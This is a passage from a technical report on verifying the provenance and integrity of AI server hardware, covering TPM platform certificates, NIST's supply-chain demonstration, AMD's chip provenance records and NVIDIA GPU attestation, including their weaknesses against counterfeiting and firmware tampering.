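3. Make the TPM prove that it holds the private endorsement key, for instance by encrypting a secret with the public key and asking the TPM to decrypt it.
4. Scan the machine's components and compare them with the list.

Anyone can copy a certificate, so a buyer who skips the third step might be looking at a valid certificate for some other computer.

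### Why the order of the measurements matters

The same TPM records which firmware the computer started with. Under the rule from the first section, each new register value is a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. For a register that starts at zero and two programs, $m_1$ and then $m_2$, the result is

$$R_2 = H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2)$$

In a toy version, the register holds two digits and starts at 00, and the "hash" of a number is its remainder after division by 97. The first program has measurement 12 and the second has measurement 34. Joining 00 to 12 gives 0012, whose remainder is 12. Joining this remainder to 34 gives 1234, whose remainder is 70, so the manufacturer would publish 70 as the reference value.

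| Measurements, in order | Register after the first | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 12, then 34 | 12 | 70 |
| 34, then 12 (same programs, wrong order) | 34 | 17 |
| 12, then 35 (second program altered) | 12 | 71 |

Changing either the order or the content changes the final value. The toy hash is too weak for real use. An intruder whose altered program left 71 in the register could extend it once more with 51. Because 7151 has a remainder of 70, the register would then hold the expected value again. A real hash like SHA-256 makes this trick impractical.

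Besides reporting, the registers can restrict the use of other things in the TPM, such as keys, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. An owner could set up a disk-encryption key that works only when the registers hold the expected values, so a server with altered firmware could not unlock its disk.

Version 1.1 lets the computer maker include a web address where buyers can find reference values for the registers, but each vendor chooses the format of those values. Diamond and colleagues say their acceptance tests could be extended to use signed reference values if manufacturers supply them. Most of the firmware checks in their demonstration used a commercial scanner from the security company Eclypsium, which records a machine's firmware on the first scan and reports later changes. It can also flag firmware that is out of date or has known vulnerabilities.

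### What happened in NIST's laboratory

NIST worked in two phases, first with laptops and then with servers. Dell, Intel, HP Inc. and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied computers. HP Inc. makes PCs, and HPE is a separate company that makes servers. The National Security Agency (NSA) contributed a checking program called HIRS, which it describes as a proof of concept unsuitable for production use.

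| Supplier | Machines | Where the buyer gets the certificate | Tool for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | Latitude laptops | The laptop's own drive | HIRS |
| Dell | PowerEdge R650 server | The server's management controller | Secured Component Verification |
| HP Inc. | EliteBook laptops | The laptop's own drive | HIRS |
| HPE | ProLiant DL360 server | Secure storage in the server | Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
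| Intel | Lenovo and HP laptops; a server with an Intel board | Intel's website | AutoVerifyTool and TSCVerifyUtil |

(The Lenovo laptop is a ThinkPad T480 in some parts of the publication and a T490 in another, which is a decent argument for having software compile these lists.)

The demonstration had three scenarios, which followed a computer from the factory to daily use. The first covered creating the certificate. During the laptop phase, NIST's staff made the certificates for the Dell and HP laptops with NSA software. In the second phase the manufacturers made them, but some of the signatures came from test systems. HPE, for example, signed its server's certificate with a demonstration certificate authority. The results for machines with test signatures show that the method can work, but not that the manufacturer's ordinary production line was issuing such certificates.

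In the second scenario, an administrator receives a computer through a channel that nobody can verify, such as a shop, and keeps it off the main network until it has passed the checks. In the demonstration, the administrator started most of the machines from a clean operating system on the laboratory's network, so that the checking tools did not have to run inside the preinstalled software. The administrator then ran the maker's tool or HIRS, scanned the firmware with Eclypsium's product and added each machine to an inventory. The genuine machines passed the checks.

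The third scenario covered computers in daily use, where the tools repeated the checks and sent the results to a dashboard. Here the NIST team also tried to make the checks fail. When they gave Intel's software a component file from a different computer, it reported a mismatch. The check also failed when they used the wrong platform certificate. To test HIRS, they accepted a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and then changed its virtual hardware, and HIRS detected the change.

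These tests are useful for checking how well the software compares two lists, but they are weak evidence about real tampering because every component swap was simulated. Diamond and colleagues describe no similar test of the Dell and HPE servers, and nobody built a counterfeit part to see whether the software would detect it.

HP Inc. also supplied tests of its own security features. In one, a laptop disabled itself when its cover was removed and stayed disabled until an administrator unlocked it. The others simulated unauthorized attempts to access the firmware settings, which HP's firmware blocked and recorded. Eclypsium's scanner also detected ordinary firmware updates, so an administrator has to work out whether a given change is an update or an attack.

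Diamond and colleagues say that they did not attempt a comprehensive test or hire people to attack the system, and that their analysis cannot identify every weakness. They excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer can't verify electronically. The second exclusion leaves out factory audits, which are about the only way to find out whether a maker's records were true when they were made.

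NIST also presents an invented case to show why a company might want provenance information. A company hurriedly buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The servers run 25% slower than the old ones and start contacting unfamiliar addresses abroad, and investigators find counterfeit parts and hidden malware. Among the possible remedies, switching to another supplier raises costs by 40% and cuts the impact by 80%, while demanding more provenance information raises costs by 20% and cuts the impact by only 20%. These numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence about real supply chains.

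NIST tested ordinary servers and no AI accelerators. Its hardware list includes no accelerators, and Intel's tool does not read them, though it does read parts such as the processor, memory, motherboard, power supplies, drives and network devices. The method should in principle work on an AI server, but the demonstration provides no direct evidence about the accelerators, which are the most valuable parts of such a machine.

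### What the manufacturers offer

All four computer suppliers also offered the services behind these tests outside the laboratory. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) listed their offerings in January 2024. Dell had one service for PCs and another for PowerEdge servers. HP Inc. offered platform certificates for its PCs, and HPE issued them with its ProLiant servers from the Gen10 generation onwards. Intel offered its Transparent Supply Chain service for machines that other companies build.

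The services check different things. For a PowerEdge server, Dell ties the certificate to the management controller, a small built-in computer for remote administration, and also records the TPM's identity. Dell's tool accepts the component data only after the controller proves that it holds the private key. Intel's tool, as Diamond and colleagues describe it, compares the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key with the one in the certificate. This check is weaker than Dell's because anyone can copy a serial number.

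McConnell's *Building Trust in Hardware* describes how Intel's service works, using its newer name, Intel Tiber Transparent Supply Chain. The contract manufacturer that builds the computer runs Intel's software at the factory to record the components and uploads the results to Intel. Intel then signs the data with a key belonging to the brand that will sell the computer. A buyer who checks the signature on a laptop may therefore be relying on the brand, Intel and a contract manufacturer the buyer may never have heard of.

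Intel's records come closest to an HBOM of any in the demonstration. They include serial numbers, part numbers, batch and lot numbers, and information about where components came from. But McConnell's example of Intel's records for a typical business laptop includes no GPU, although McConnell mentions GPUs among the components a computer brand specifies.

The companies also handle repairs differently. When someone replaces a part legitimately, the old certificate no longer matches, and the next check fails. For Dell's servers, Dell technicians generate a new list and the company signs it. Intel signs an updated record after the administrator uploads the new configuration. For the laptops that used HIRS, the organisation that owned them could issue its own delta certificate. This is convenient, but an insider who controlled the organisation's signing key could approve a malicious replacement.

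### Version 2.0 and CISA's fields

Version 1.1 of the certificate has no field for where a component was made, a serious gap for anyone tracing a server to its factories. The Trusted Computing Group set out to add such a field in version 2.0. Schiffman and Wiseman presented the plan four months after CISA published its HBOM template. They said platform certificates already supported many of the template's fields and could be extended to cover the rest, and they asked members of CISA's working group to review the draft by the end of January 2024.

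The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.0 on July 29, 2024 and replaced it with version 2.1 on January 27, 2026. The group now presents the component list as a response to calls for HBOMs. Version 2.1 also works with roots of trust other than TPMs, and it has standard ways to describe parts that connect through PCIe, the usual connection for plug-in cards. That should make it easier to list GPUs consistently.

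Under the newer versions, a component's entry consists of separate traits, such as its maker, model and serial number, and a company can add others. The NSA's *All Classes and Interfaces*, the reference pages for the agency's certificate-making software, lists traits for country of origin and for geographic location, which can be as precise as a street address. A computer maker could use the location trait to name the plant that made a component.

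A buyer can't check these entries the way the NIST team checked a component list. A scan can read a memory module's serial number, but it can't detect where the module was made. A fab address in a platform certificate is therefore the supplier's claim, even though the list that contains it is tied to a TPM.

Older software may also lose the new information. The NSA's program now produces version 2.x certificates by default but can still make the older kinds for organisations whose checking tools need them. The NSA's *Which Spec Version?* warns that some version 2.x entries have no exact equivalent in the older formats. A factory's address would probably be lost, since a version 1.1 component entry has no place for it.

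### Parts that copy a number or say nothing

The biggest weakness in all these systems is that most parts only report a few details when software queries them, whereas the TPM can prove its identity with a signature. For example, an attacker could replace one memory module in the eight-GPU server. The scan would catch a new module that has its own serial number. But if the attacker had programmed it with the old module's serial number, maker and model, the scan would miss the swap and the signature on the certificate would still be valid.

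An attacker could also add a part instead of replacing one. A tiny chip that taps the wires on the motherboard does not have to be detectable by the scanning software. It would not be on the factory's list or in the buyer's scan, so the two would match. Someone would have to inspect the board to find it.

The manufacturer builds its list by scanning the parts in the finished machine. If a counterfeit module got into the factory's stock before this scan, the manufacturer will unknowingly sign it into the certificate as an original part, and every later check will confirm that it is still there.

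Malicious firmware is another problem, because much of what a scan finds comes from a table that the firmware supplies. Starting from a clean operating system, as NIST did, doesn't solve this, because altered firmware could give that system a copy of the factory's list. A buyer who also compared the TPM's measurements with trustworthy reference values would have a good chance of catching the alteration, but the NIST team had to leave signed reference values for later.

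The manufacturers' solution is to give components their own signing keys. For example, the three Seagate hard drives that the NIST team attached to the Intel server each have a private key and certificates from Seagate. Intel's software checked that the certificates led back to Seagate's root key and sent the drive a challenge, which the drive signed. The software then sent a random nonce and got back a signed message with hashes of the drive's firmware. A fake drive with a copied serial number would fail both tests unless the counterfeiter had also extracted a key.

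The first test used a timestamp as the challenge, which was a small flaw. Someone with temporary access to a real drive could have it sign a series of future timestamps and replay the answers later. The random nonce in the second test prevents this. The team checked the firmware hashes against correct values that it had received privately and loaded into Intel's tool. Ideally, Seagate would have published those values for anyone to use.

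Diamond and colleagues expected other components to follow, and named a common protocol, SPDM, that would let a computer communicate securely with its parts. Version 1.1 of the certificate format already allowed an entry to refer to a component's own platform certificate, so a buyer could follow a tree of certificates from the server to its boards and then to the parts on them. Newer versions can also include a component's public key. The NSA's *TCG Component RIM* describes signed reference values for the firmware of individual components, including graphics adapters, and these also support SPDM.

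This would be a large improvement for the eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's GPUs can sign reports about themselves, so a server maker could put the GPUs' public keys in the platform certificate, and a buyer could then confirm that the eight GPUs in the machine are the ones installed at the factory. The check would still miss the hidden chip on the motherboard, because it only covers parts that sign. A GPU's signature also covers the GPU as a whole, so a buyer who wants to know which plant made the dies, or who made the memory beside them, needs a record from the company that assembled the package.

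## AMD's signed records of where each chip was made

A record of which plant made a chip's dies usually has to come from the chip's designer, because the designer hires the foundry and the packaging plant and receives data from both. AMD, which designs server processors and AI accelerators, offers such records through its Device Provenance Service. A customer scans the barcode on a product or enters the chip's serial number, and AMD returns a signed HBOM for that individual chip. Customers with many chips to check can connect their own software to the service.

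The HBOM follows CISA's template and uses the draft hardware format of SPDX 3.1. AMD's fields describe one chip and include the fab, the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on that wafer. An engineer who found a fault in one processor could use these fields to ask AMD which other processors contain dies from the same wafer.

AMD also has a function called HBOM Endorsement for customers who already have an HBOM, perhaps from a reseller. AMD compares the HBOM with its own records and checks the signature, which would reveal whether a reseller had changed "Taiwan" to "Arizona". The customer also has to compare the serial number in the HBOM with the one on the chip, because AMD's check would not detect a genuine HBOM that belongs to a different chip.

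### Which chips the service covers

AMD gives no launch date for the service, but it probably dates from late 2025 or 2026. AMD's Prabhu Jayanna presented the idea in 2025 at SEMICON West, a trade show run by the chip industry association SEMI. According to SEMI's account, *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Jayanna organized the talk around traceability, authenticity and auditability, and AMD now advertises the service under the same three headings. The first candidate version of SPDX 3.1 came out in January 2026.

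AMD is just as vague about which products the service covers. It says that initial coverage focuses on "AMD silicon components" and that subsystems and reference designs will follow, but it does not name a product line. AMD's Instinct AI accelerators are a large business. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes a partnership in which Anthropic will deploy up to 2 gigawatts of the Instinct MI455X. The service may cover these accelerators, since they are silicon components, but AMD does not say so. Its example serial numbers, the Public Serial Number (PSN) and the Processor Product Identification Number, suggest that it had ordinary processors in mind.

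For the eight-GPU NVIDIA server, then, the service could at best give the origin of the central processors, if they happened to be AMD's.

AMD names export violations as one reason to want provenance. The data it promises covers the chip "from design hand-off to finished silicon", so it doesn't include sales. An investigator with a smuggled processor could use the HBOM to find which wafer it came from, but would have to ask AMD separately who bought it.

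### One die on its way through the factories

AMD has not published its factory procedure in detail, but other companies and open-source projects have described theirs, and the main steps are similar. Suppose TSMC is making a die for an AMD server processor, and the die sits at column 17, row 9 of a wafer.

Wafers move through a fab in lots, typically of 25, and each wafer has an engraved, machine-readable number, so TSMC's production system can log the lot, the wafer and the building. A die is distinguishable from its neighbours only by its position on the wafer until someone sets its fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, starts from chips whose fuses are all at zero.

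A false entry at this stage would be hard to catch. If TSMC moved a lot to another plant and its system still recorded the usual one, AMD might notice from the shipping papers, but not from the chips' performance, which would be just as good. TSMC has little reason to deceive a major customer about this, so a false entry is more likely to be a mistake than a lie.

The next step is wafer sort, in which a machine touches probes to every die and records which ones work. This is also a convenient time to give each die a number. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a procedure for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, in which the test contractor unlocks the die, tests it, records its device identifier with the results, and can lock it again before it goes to the packaging plant. Some chipmakers build the identifier from the lot, wafer and coordinates. AMD's PSN is a random number, so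 tracing a chip to its origin requires a database that links the PSN to the die's position on the wafer, which is column 17, row 9 in this example.

If the tester were misaligned by one column, every die would get its neighbour's coordinates. AMD would probably find out, because the packaging plant would pick up bad dies and leave good ones behind, and failures would jump at the next test. If someone typed in the wrong lot number for a good wafer, failures would not rise, so that test would not reveal the mistake.

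### How the die gets a certified key

During wafer sort, the die can also get its cryptographic identity. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe how this happens in a contractor's factory. Intel's key generation business sells services of this kind. *Platform Security Services Overview* (Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, 2023) places that business within a company called DCP.

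The die first needs a key pair. It can derive one from accidental physical differences between pieces of silicon or from an on-chip random number generator, or the manufacturer can generate the pair elsewhere and inject it. The tester then reads out the public key and puts it in a manifest, a file that also contains the die's unique identifier. The factory signs the manifest and sends it to a certificate facility, which turns each public key into a formal signing request. A certificate authority then signs the identity certificate. The authority's own key may be kept at a secure site with no network connection.

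The certificate is sent back to the factory, where a machine writes it into the chip during the final tests and then blocks access to the storage. Similarly, each NVIDIA BlueField-3 network processor leaves production with its own certificate in write-protected memory (NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*).

If a die generates its own key pair, the private key never leaves the die. Injection is riskier because the private key exists outside the chip for a while. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from the Open Compute Project, a group of data-centre companies, recommends that devices generate their own keys. It acknowledges that manufacturers often prefer injection, which is faster and lets them test large batches of keys for a lack of randomness that can't be detected from a single chip. Manufacturers have to report which method they used.

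The process is weakest when the factory reads out the key, because a new die does not yet have the credentials that a finished chip uses to prove its identity to a buyer. The Open Compute Project therefore requires this step to happen in a trusted facility with a secure channel to the device, but in the same specification it tells designers to assume a hostile manufacturing environment. These two instructions fit together awkwardly, and the second may be more realistic for a contractor's test floor in another country.

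An employee of the test contractor could add an extra public key to the manifest before the factory signs it. The certificate facility cannot tell that the key came from a laptop, so it would issue a certificate, and the employee could then make any device pass as a genuine chip.

Only counting would reveal this. The Open Compute Project recommends auditing the number of certificates signed and the numbers of parts produced and scrapped. If a factory had received 10,000 certificates, passed 9,700 chips and scrapped 280, an auditor would ask what happened to the other 20 certificates. But the totals would balance if an employee recorded a working, certified chip as scrap and took it home. That chip would be real AMD silicon with a real key, sold without AMD's knowledge, and an auditor could discover the theft only by inspecting the scrap.

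### Into the package

The working dies go to a packaging plant. Once the wafer has been cut, nobody can see which position a die came from, so the record depends on the log of the machine that picked up each die and placed it in a package. A large server processor can contain more than a dozen dies, and its HBOM would need to list the lot, wafer and coordinates of each one.

If an operator loads the wrong wafer, the log will give the wrong origin for every die the machine picks from it. The plant can catch this at package test by reading each die's electronic number and comparing it with the log. This check doesn't work for parts without a readable number, such as a plain silicon interposer. Finally, the plant prints a serial number and barcode on the package. If the printer were off by one, each buyer would look up the record of the next chip in the tray.

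Certificate mix-ups are easier to detect than wafer data mix-ups. A chip given another chip's certificate will fail the first time anyone challenges it, because its private key doesn't match the certificate. But if the factory attaches one chip's wafer data to another, the HBOM will look normal and AMD will sign it.

### A number anyone can copy

AMD's lookup has the same weakness as SPDX's shared ledger of chip numbers. If a counterfeiter printed an expensive processor's number on a cheap one, AMD's service would return an accurate HBOM with a valid signature, but it would describe the expensive processor rather than the chip being checked.

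Random numbers help a little because they are hard to guess, but a counterfeiter who has seen one genuine chip can copy its number. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the PSN as an eight-byte random number, which allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ values. If AMD had made a billion chips, a guessed number would match one of them about once in 18 billion tries.

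AMD tells buyers of retail processors to examine the hologram on the box, scan a QR code, and check that the serial number on the processor matches the label. These steps make counterfeiting harder but don't test the silicon itself.

AMD's EPYC server processors can prove their identity by signing attestations with a key that AMD derives "from chip-unique secrets", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The key depends on the versions of the chip's security firmware, so it changes after a security update. Anyone with the chip's hardware identifier can download the matching certificate from AMD. That certificate contains the product name, the firmware security levels and the hardware identifier, but it doesn't identify the fab, lot or wafer the chip came from.

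AMD (2024) introduced another identity feature, AMD Device Identity, with its Ryzen AI PRO 300 processors for business laptops. AMD (2025) says it cryptographically verifies that the silicon is genuine. AMD does not connect it to the HBOM service.

| What AMD offers | Does the chip prove its identity with a key? | Does the buyer learn where it was made? |
|---|---|---|
| Device Provenance Service | No; the customer submits a number | Yes, down to the position on the wafer |
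| EPYC chip certificate | Yes | No |
| AMD Device Identity on Ryzen PRO | Yes, by AMD's description | Not from the feature as AMD describes it |
| Retail label and QR code | No | No |

AMD offers an origin record that customers look up by number and, separately, keys with no origin data attached. A buyer might be able to link the two. On Turin-generation EPYC processors, the hardware identifier in the certificate is based on the PSN, which is also one of the numbers the provenance service accepts. The buyer could have the processor sign a fresh nonce, check the certificate, read the identifier from it, and request the HBOM for that identifier. If the chip had been relabelled as a more expensive one, the buyer would then get the record for the actual chip.

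AMD's specification doesn't mention this use, which would work only if the certificate and the HBOM contained the same identifier. For the older Milan and Genoa processors, the certificate has a different, 64-byte identifier, so AMD would have to supply the link between the two. It would be much simpler for AMD to put the public key, or a hash of it, into the HBOM.

EPYC keys also require a different kind of trust from those in Intel's factory procedure, where the certificate facility never handles a secret. AMD creates each EPYC certificate on request, and customers can request certificates even for firmware that AMD has not released. AMD can apparently calculate a chip's future public keys without access to the chip, which implies that it keeps secret material for every chip. Anyone who stole that material could imitate AMD's processors.

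### Whose data AMD is signing

AMD advertises "cryptographically verifiable traceability". More precisely, according to its FAQ, customers can verify that AMD issued the information and that nobody has altered it since. AMD does not own the fabs, so the fab, lot and wafer entries originate with a foundry, and much of the data about later steps comes from packaging and test contractors. AMD signs the combined record with a single signature. In the approach that Schiffman and Wiseman presented, each company in the supply chain signs its own list, so an investigator could at least see whose statement was wrong.

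AMD discloses its reliance on contractors' data in a different kind of record, the material declaration, which lists the substances in a product for environmental purposes. AMD (2024) published one for the XCVP1802, a programmable chip that weighs 47.5 grams in its package. The main silicon die accounts for 3 percent of that weight, and the substrate and a metal stiffening ring for almost 90 percent. The declaration gives the weight of each substance to the microgram, including 8.608107 grams of copper in the substrate. In a notice at the end, AMD states that contractors supplied all of the data and that it "has not independently verified" the data's accuracy or completeness.

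That notice doesn't cover HBOMs, so it doesn't show that AMD is equally relaxed about where its dies come from. AMD pays for wafers and has to trace defects, so it has good commercial reasons to keep accurate lot and wafer records, which it can compare with test results. It has less incentive to record the fab's location correctly, because a processor with the wrong fab in its record will perform normally and AMD may never have a reason to check.

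Jayanna's answer to this problem is independent auditing. SEMI reports the argument that outside review keeps provenance data from being merely a company's own assertion. AMD says its service enables third-party audits, but it names no auditor and gives no results. An auditor who compared AMD's database with the foundry's files would find copying errors but miss anything the foundry had recorded wrongly. To find those mistakes, the auditor would need the fab's machine logs, the wafers' shipping papers, or the chip itself.

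## How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity and firmware

Each NVIDIA GPU can sign a report on its identity and firmware with a key that a counterfeiter can't read off the package, but the report contains no information about the factories that made the GPU. AMD's provenance service does let a buyer trace a die to its wafer, but it looks the chip up by a number that anyone can copy.

NVIDIA first offered this with the H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. The main purpose was confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's data from the cloud company that rents out the GPU. NVIDIA has not published a full specification, so the most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by outside researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They pieced the system together by intercepting messages between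 an H100 and its driver and comparing them with NVIDIA's papers, patents and open-source code.

### Attesting one H100

Suppose an AI company rents one H100 and will upload its model only if the GPU passes attestation. The company's verifier runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. It generates a nonce of 32 random bytes, which the GPU must include in its report.

The verifier also collects a chain of five certificates:

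| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Ties the key that signs reports to this GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies one particular NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | The driver | Belongs to the authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Model | The driver | Covers the GPU model, to judge by its name |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Serves as the starting point of trust, signed by NVIDIA itself |

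The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a fake root with a chain of fake certificates beneath it.

The GPU uses two private keys. NVIDIA burns the identity key, which never changes, into fuses while making the chip. The GPU derives the attestation key by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

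NVIDIA can revoke a certificate whose signature is still valid, so the verifier asks NVIDIA's online revocation service about the certificates in the chain. The service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its attestation software can return, the verifier checks that each answer contains the nonce from its own request. An attacker therefore can't replay a "good" answer from before the revocation. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning.

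If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report, and the GPU signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, most of which are used only as hashes for comparison. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then downloads two reference files from NVIDIA, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.

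Finally, the verifier compares the report's measurements with the values in the two files. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows the layout of a reference file. Each entry has a number, a hash, an active/inactive flag and a count of acceptable alternative values. The hashes are 48 bytes long because NVIDIA uses SHA-384, which is related to SHA-256 but has a longer output.

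NVIDIA's guide has zeros where the hashes would go, so the table below uses two sentences as stand-ins for firmware. The published firmware is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the altered firmware is the same sentence with a full stop added.

| Source of the value | SHA-384 value, in hexadecimal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference file | `ca737f1014a48f4c0b6dd43cb177b0afd9e5169367544c494011e3317dbf9a509cb1e5dc1e85a941bbee3d7f2afbc9b1` | |
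| GPU with the published firmware | `ca737f1014a48f4c0b6dd43cb177b0afd9e5169367544c494011e3317dbf9a509cb1e5dc1e85a941bbee3d7f2afbc9b1` | Match |
| GPU with the altered firmware | `ed892481d8272ca6df370bf706e4d7bc1b5739fa2177aae6c50e946678718fc67a7af2819a021c2fc34e91bdb63409d7` | Mismatch |

All 96 digits must match. If a comparison fails, NVIDIA's software lists the numbers of the mismatched records. If everything passes, the customer can switch the GPU into its ready state and load the model.

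For a server with eight H100s, the verifier would repeat this eight times and receive 512 records.

### Why the processor has to attest as well

NVIDIA divides its measurements into six groups: the GPU's fixed hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during startup, its state while running, the microcode that the driver loads onto it, and some proprietary signed data. The reference file for the microcode is called the driver file, a name that has misled at least one user.

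A user on NVIDIA's developer forum compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and expected attestation to fail, but it passed. The reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, was that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

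The GPU's report doesn't cover the kernel driver, because the driver runs on the processor and the GPU can't inspect software on another chip. This is a big gap, because the driver negotiates the keys that encrypt everything passing between the processor and the GPU. A doctored driver could leak those keys while the GPU still produced a valid report. The processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, therefore has to cover the driver. It runs the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory and signs a measurement of the software the machine started with, so the customer can check that this software included the right driver.

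Intel (2026) says that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own, and recommends attesting the GPU and the processor together. Its Trust Authority service takes reports from the processor and up to eight GPUs and returns one signed result. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends also turning on Secure Boot, which limits the virtual machine to GPU drivers signed by the maker of its operating system.

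A customer who relies on both reports is exposed to the weaknesses of both chips. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. They point out that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protections too, because all the sensitive data starts there.

Someone who only wants to know which GPUs a company owns needs the processor's TEE much less, because the GPU's signature over a fresh nonce is valid whatever software relays it. The signature shows that a genuine GPU responded, but not where that GPU was. A dishonest operator could forward the nonce to a GPU in another building and send back that GPU's report.

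### When a repair looks like tampering

NVIDIA's H100 and related GPUs use HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory divided into channels. If a channel is faulty, some Hopper GPUs can be repaired during the tests that come before a customer returns the GPU. The repair sets fuses that permanently disable the channel, and the GPU then works normally.

The repair also changes the hardware configuration that the GPU measures. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new configuration as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA published an advisory explaining that such failures are not a security vulnerability and telling customers to upgrade. (The advisory's title gives the affected drivers as r550.0 to r550.90.12, but the list inside it also includes 550.113, so an administrator who read only the title could have missed one.)

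The advisory suggests that customers show it to their security teams as evidence that a failure has an innocent cause. Relying on the advisory alone is risky because the mismatch only shows that a measurement differs from the reference value, and a team that assumes the memory repair caused it could miss an attack. Upgrading the driver and attesting again is a much better test. If the GPU then passes, the repair was very likely the cause. If it still fails, the customer needs another explanation.

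Another innocent mismatch can occur on Google Cloud, which warns that its GPUs may fail at record 9 and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. In the meantime, customers have to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside doesn't help.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists four possible causes of a mismatch: incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software, or harmful activity. It advises customers to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch persists, it advises them to stop using the machine and report the problem to its owner. This advice is sensible when the owner is a reputable cloud company with a broken GPU, but it is not much use to a customer who suspects the owner.

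Frequent innocent failures weaken security because they make malicious firmware harder to find. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100s, 500 have had a memory repair and one has malicious firmware. These numbers are invented, but the ratio is plausible because memory faults are routine and firmware attacks on GPUs are rare. Under an old driver, all 501 GPUs would fail attestation. Someone investigating the failures one by one would probably find innocent causes for a couple of hundred before reaching the GPU with malicious firmware, and might well stop looking before then.

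The fix also creates a problem for provenance records. Newer drivers now accept repaired GPUs, so a pass no longer implies that the memory is in its factory condition. A buyer of used H100s would like to know which ones have channels switched off, but the overall result is the same whether or not they do.

A genuine GPU would fail at the download stage, before any comparison, if NVIDIA's service had no reference file for its firmware version. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, another forum thread, a prospective buyer of an H200, a later Hopper GPU, mentioned a report that the file for one VBIOS version was missing. The buyer found a file for what seemed to be a newer version, but not for that one. NVIDIA advises customers not to use versions whose reference files are missing.

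### What a match leaves open

A match means that the GPU started with firmware that NVIDIA published for that version, including any flaws in it.

An H100 can pass attestation despite security weaknesses, because those weaknesses may be in the design that NVIDIA shipped. The IBM and Ohio State team found such weaknesses when it examined six routes by which data travels between the CPU and an H100. On the route that carries commands to the GPU's control processor, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the accompanying bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A hostile host could see when commands were sent, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by editing that data. NVIDIA also left some signals unprotected on the route for wiping the GPU's memory. The team reported these problems to NVIDIA.

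Old firmware can also pass, because the verifier chooses its reference files by the version numbers in the GPU's report. A GPU running a two-year-old VBIOS is compared with the file for that version, so an operator could leave a known vulnerability unpatched by never updating. NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking the certificate behind the old reference file, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software tells users to switch versions when a driver or VBIOS has been revoked. Because the result includes the driver and VBIOS version numbers, a customer can also set a minimum version and reject anything older without waiting for NVIDIA.

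Reference files can also cover less than a customer would expect. For some of its other devices, NVIDIA says that certain measurements have no reference value and that verifiers should ignore them. This is reasonable engineering, since a few measurements probably differ from one machine to the next, but verifiers would miss any change in the measurements they ignore.

### What happens to a recorded hash after an update

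Suppose the buyer of an eight-GPU server records every firmware hash on delivery and puts the list in the server's HBOM. The first firmware update makes the list out of date. An inspector a year later will find that the hashes in the HBOM differ from those in the GPUs' reports, but can't tell from the mismatch alone whether someone updated the firmware or installed malicious firmware.

The inspector can tell the two situations apart by checking the new report against NVIDIA's reference files for the new version. If they match, the change was an official update. The old hash is still a useful record of what the GPU was running on the day of delivery, if the buyer also wrote down the date and version.

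A buyer who wants to recognise the same eight GPUs later is better off storing the certificate for each GPU's identity key than the one for its attestation key, because the identity key stays the same for the life of the GPU. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so an update may change it.

The certificates for reference files also expire. In a sample result that Intel published for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the two reference files expire in October and December 2027, while each GPU's certificate chain lasts until the last day of 9999. NVIDIA advises moving to a newer version when a reference file's certificate expires. That works for a machine in use, but not for an investigator in 2030 who wants to verify a report from 2026. Anyone keeping attestation reports as evidence should therefore keep the reference files and the revocation answers with them, ideally with a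 trustworthy timestamp.

### What the certificates leave out about origin

The certificate chain is good evidence that NVIDIA certified the GPU and that it is the stated model. The attestation result also identifies the individual GPU by a long number, which an investigator could compare with NVIDIA's records if NVIDIA agreed to help.

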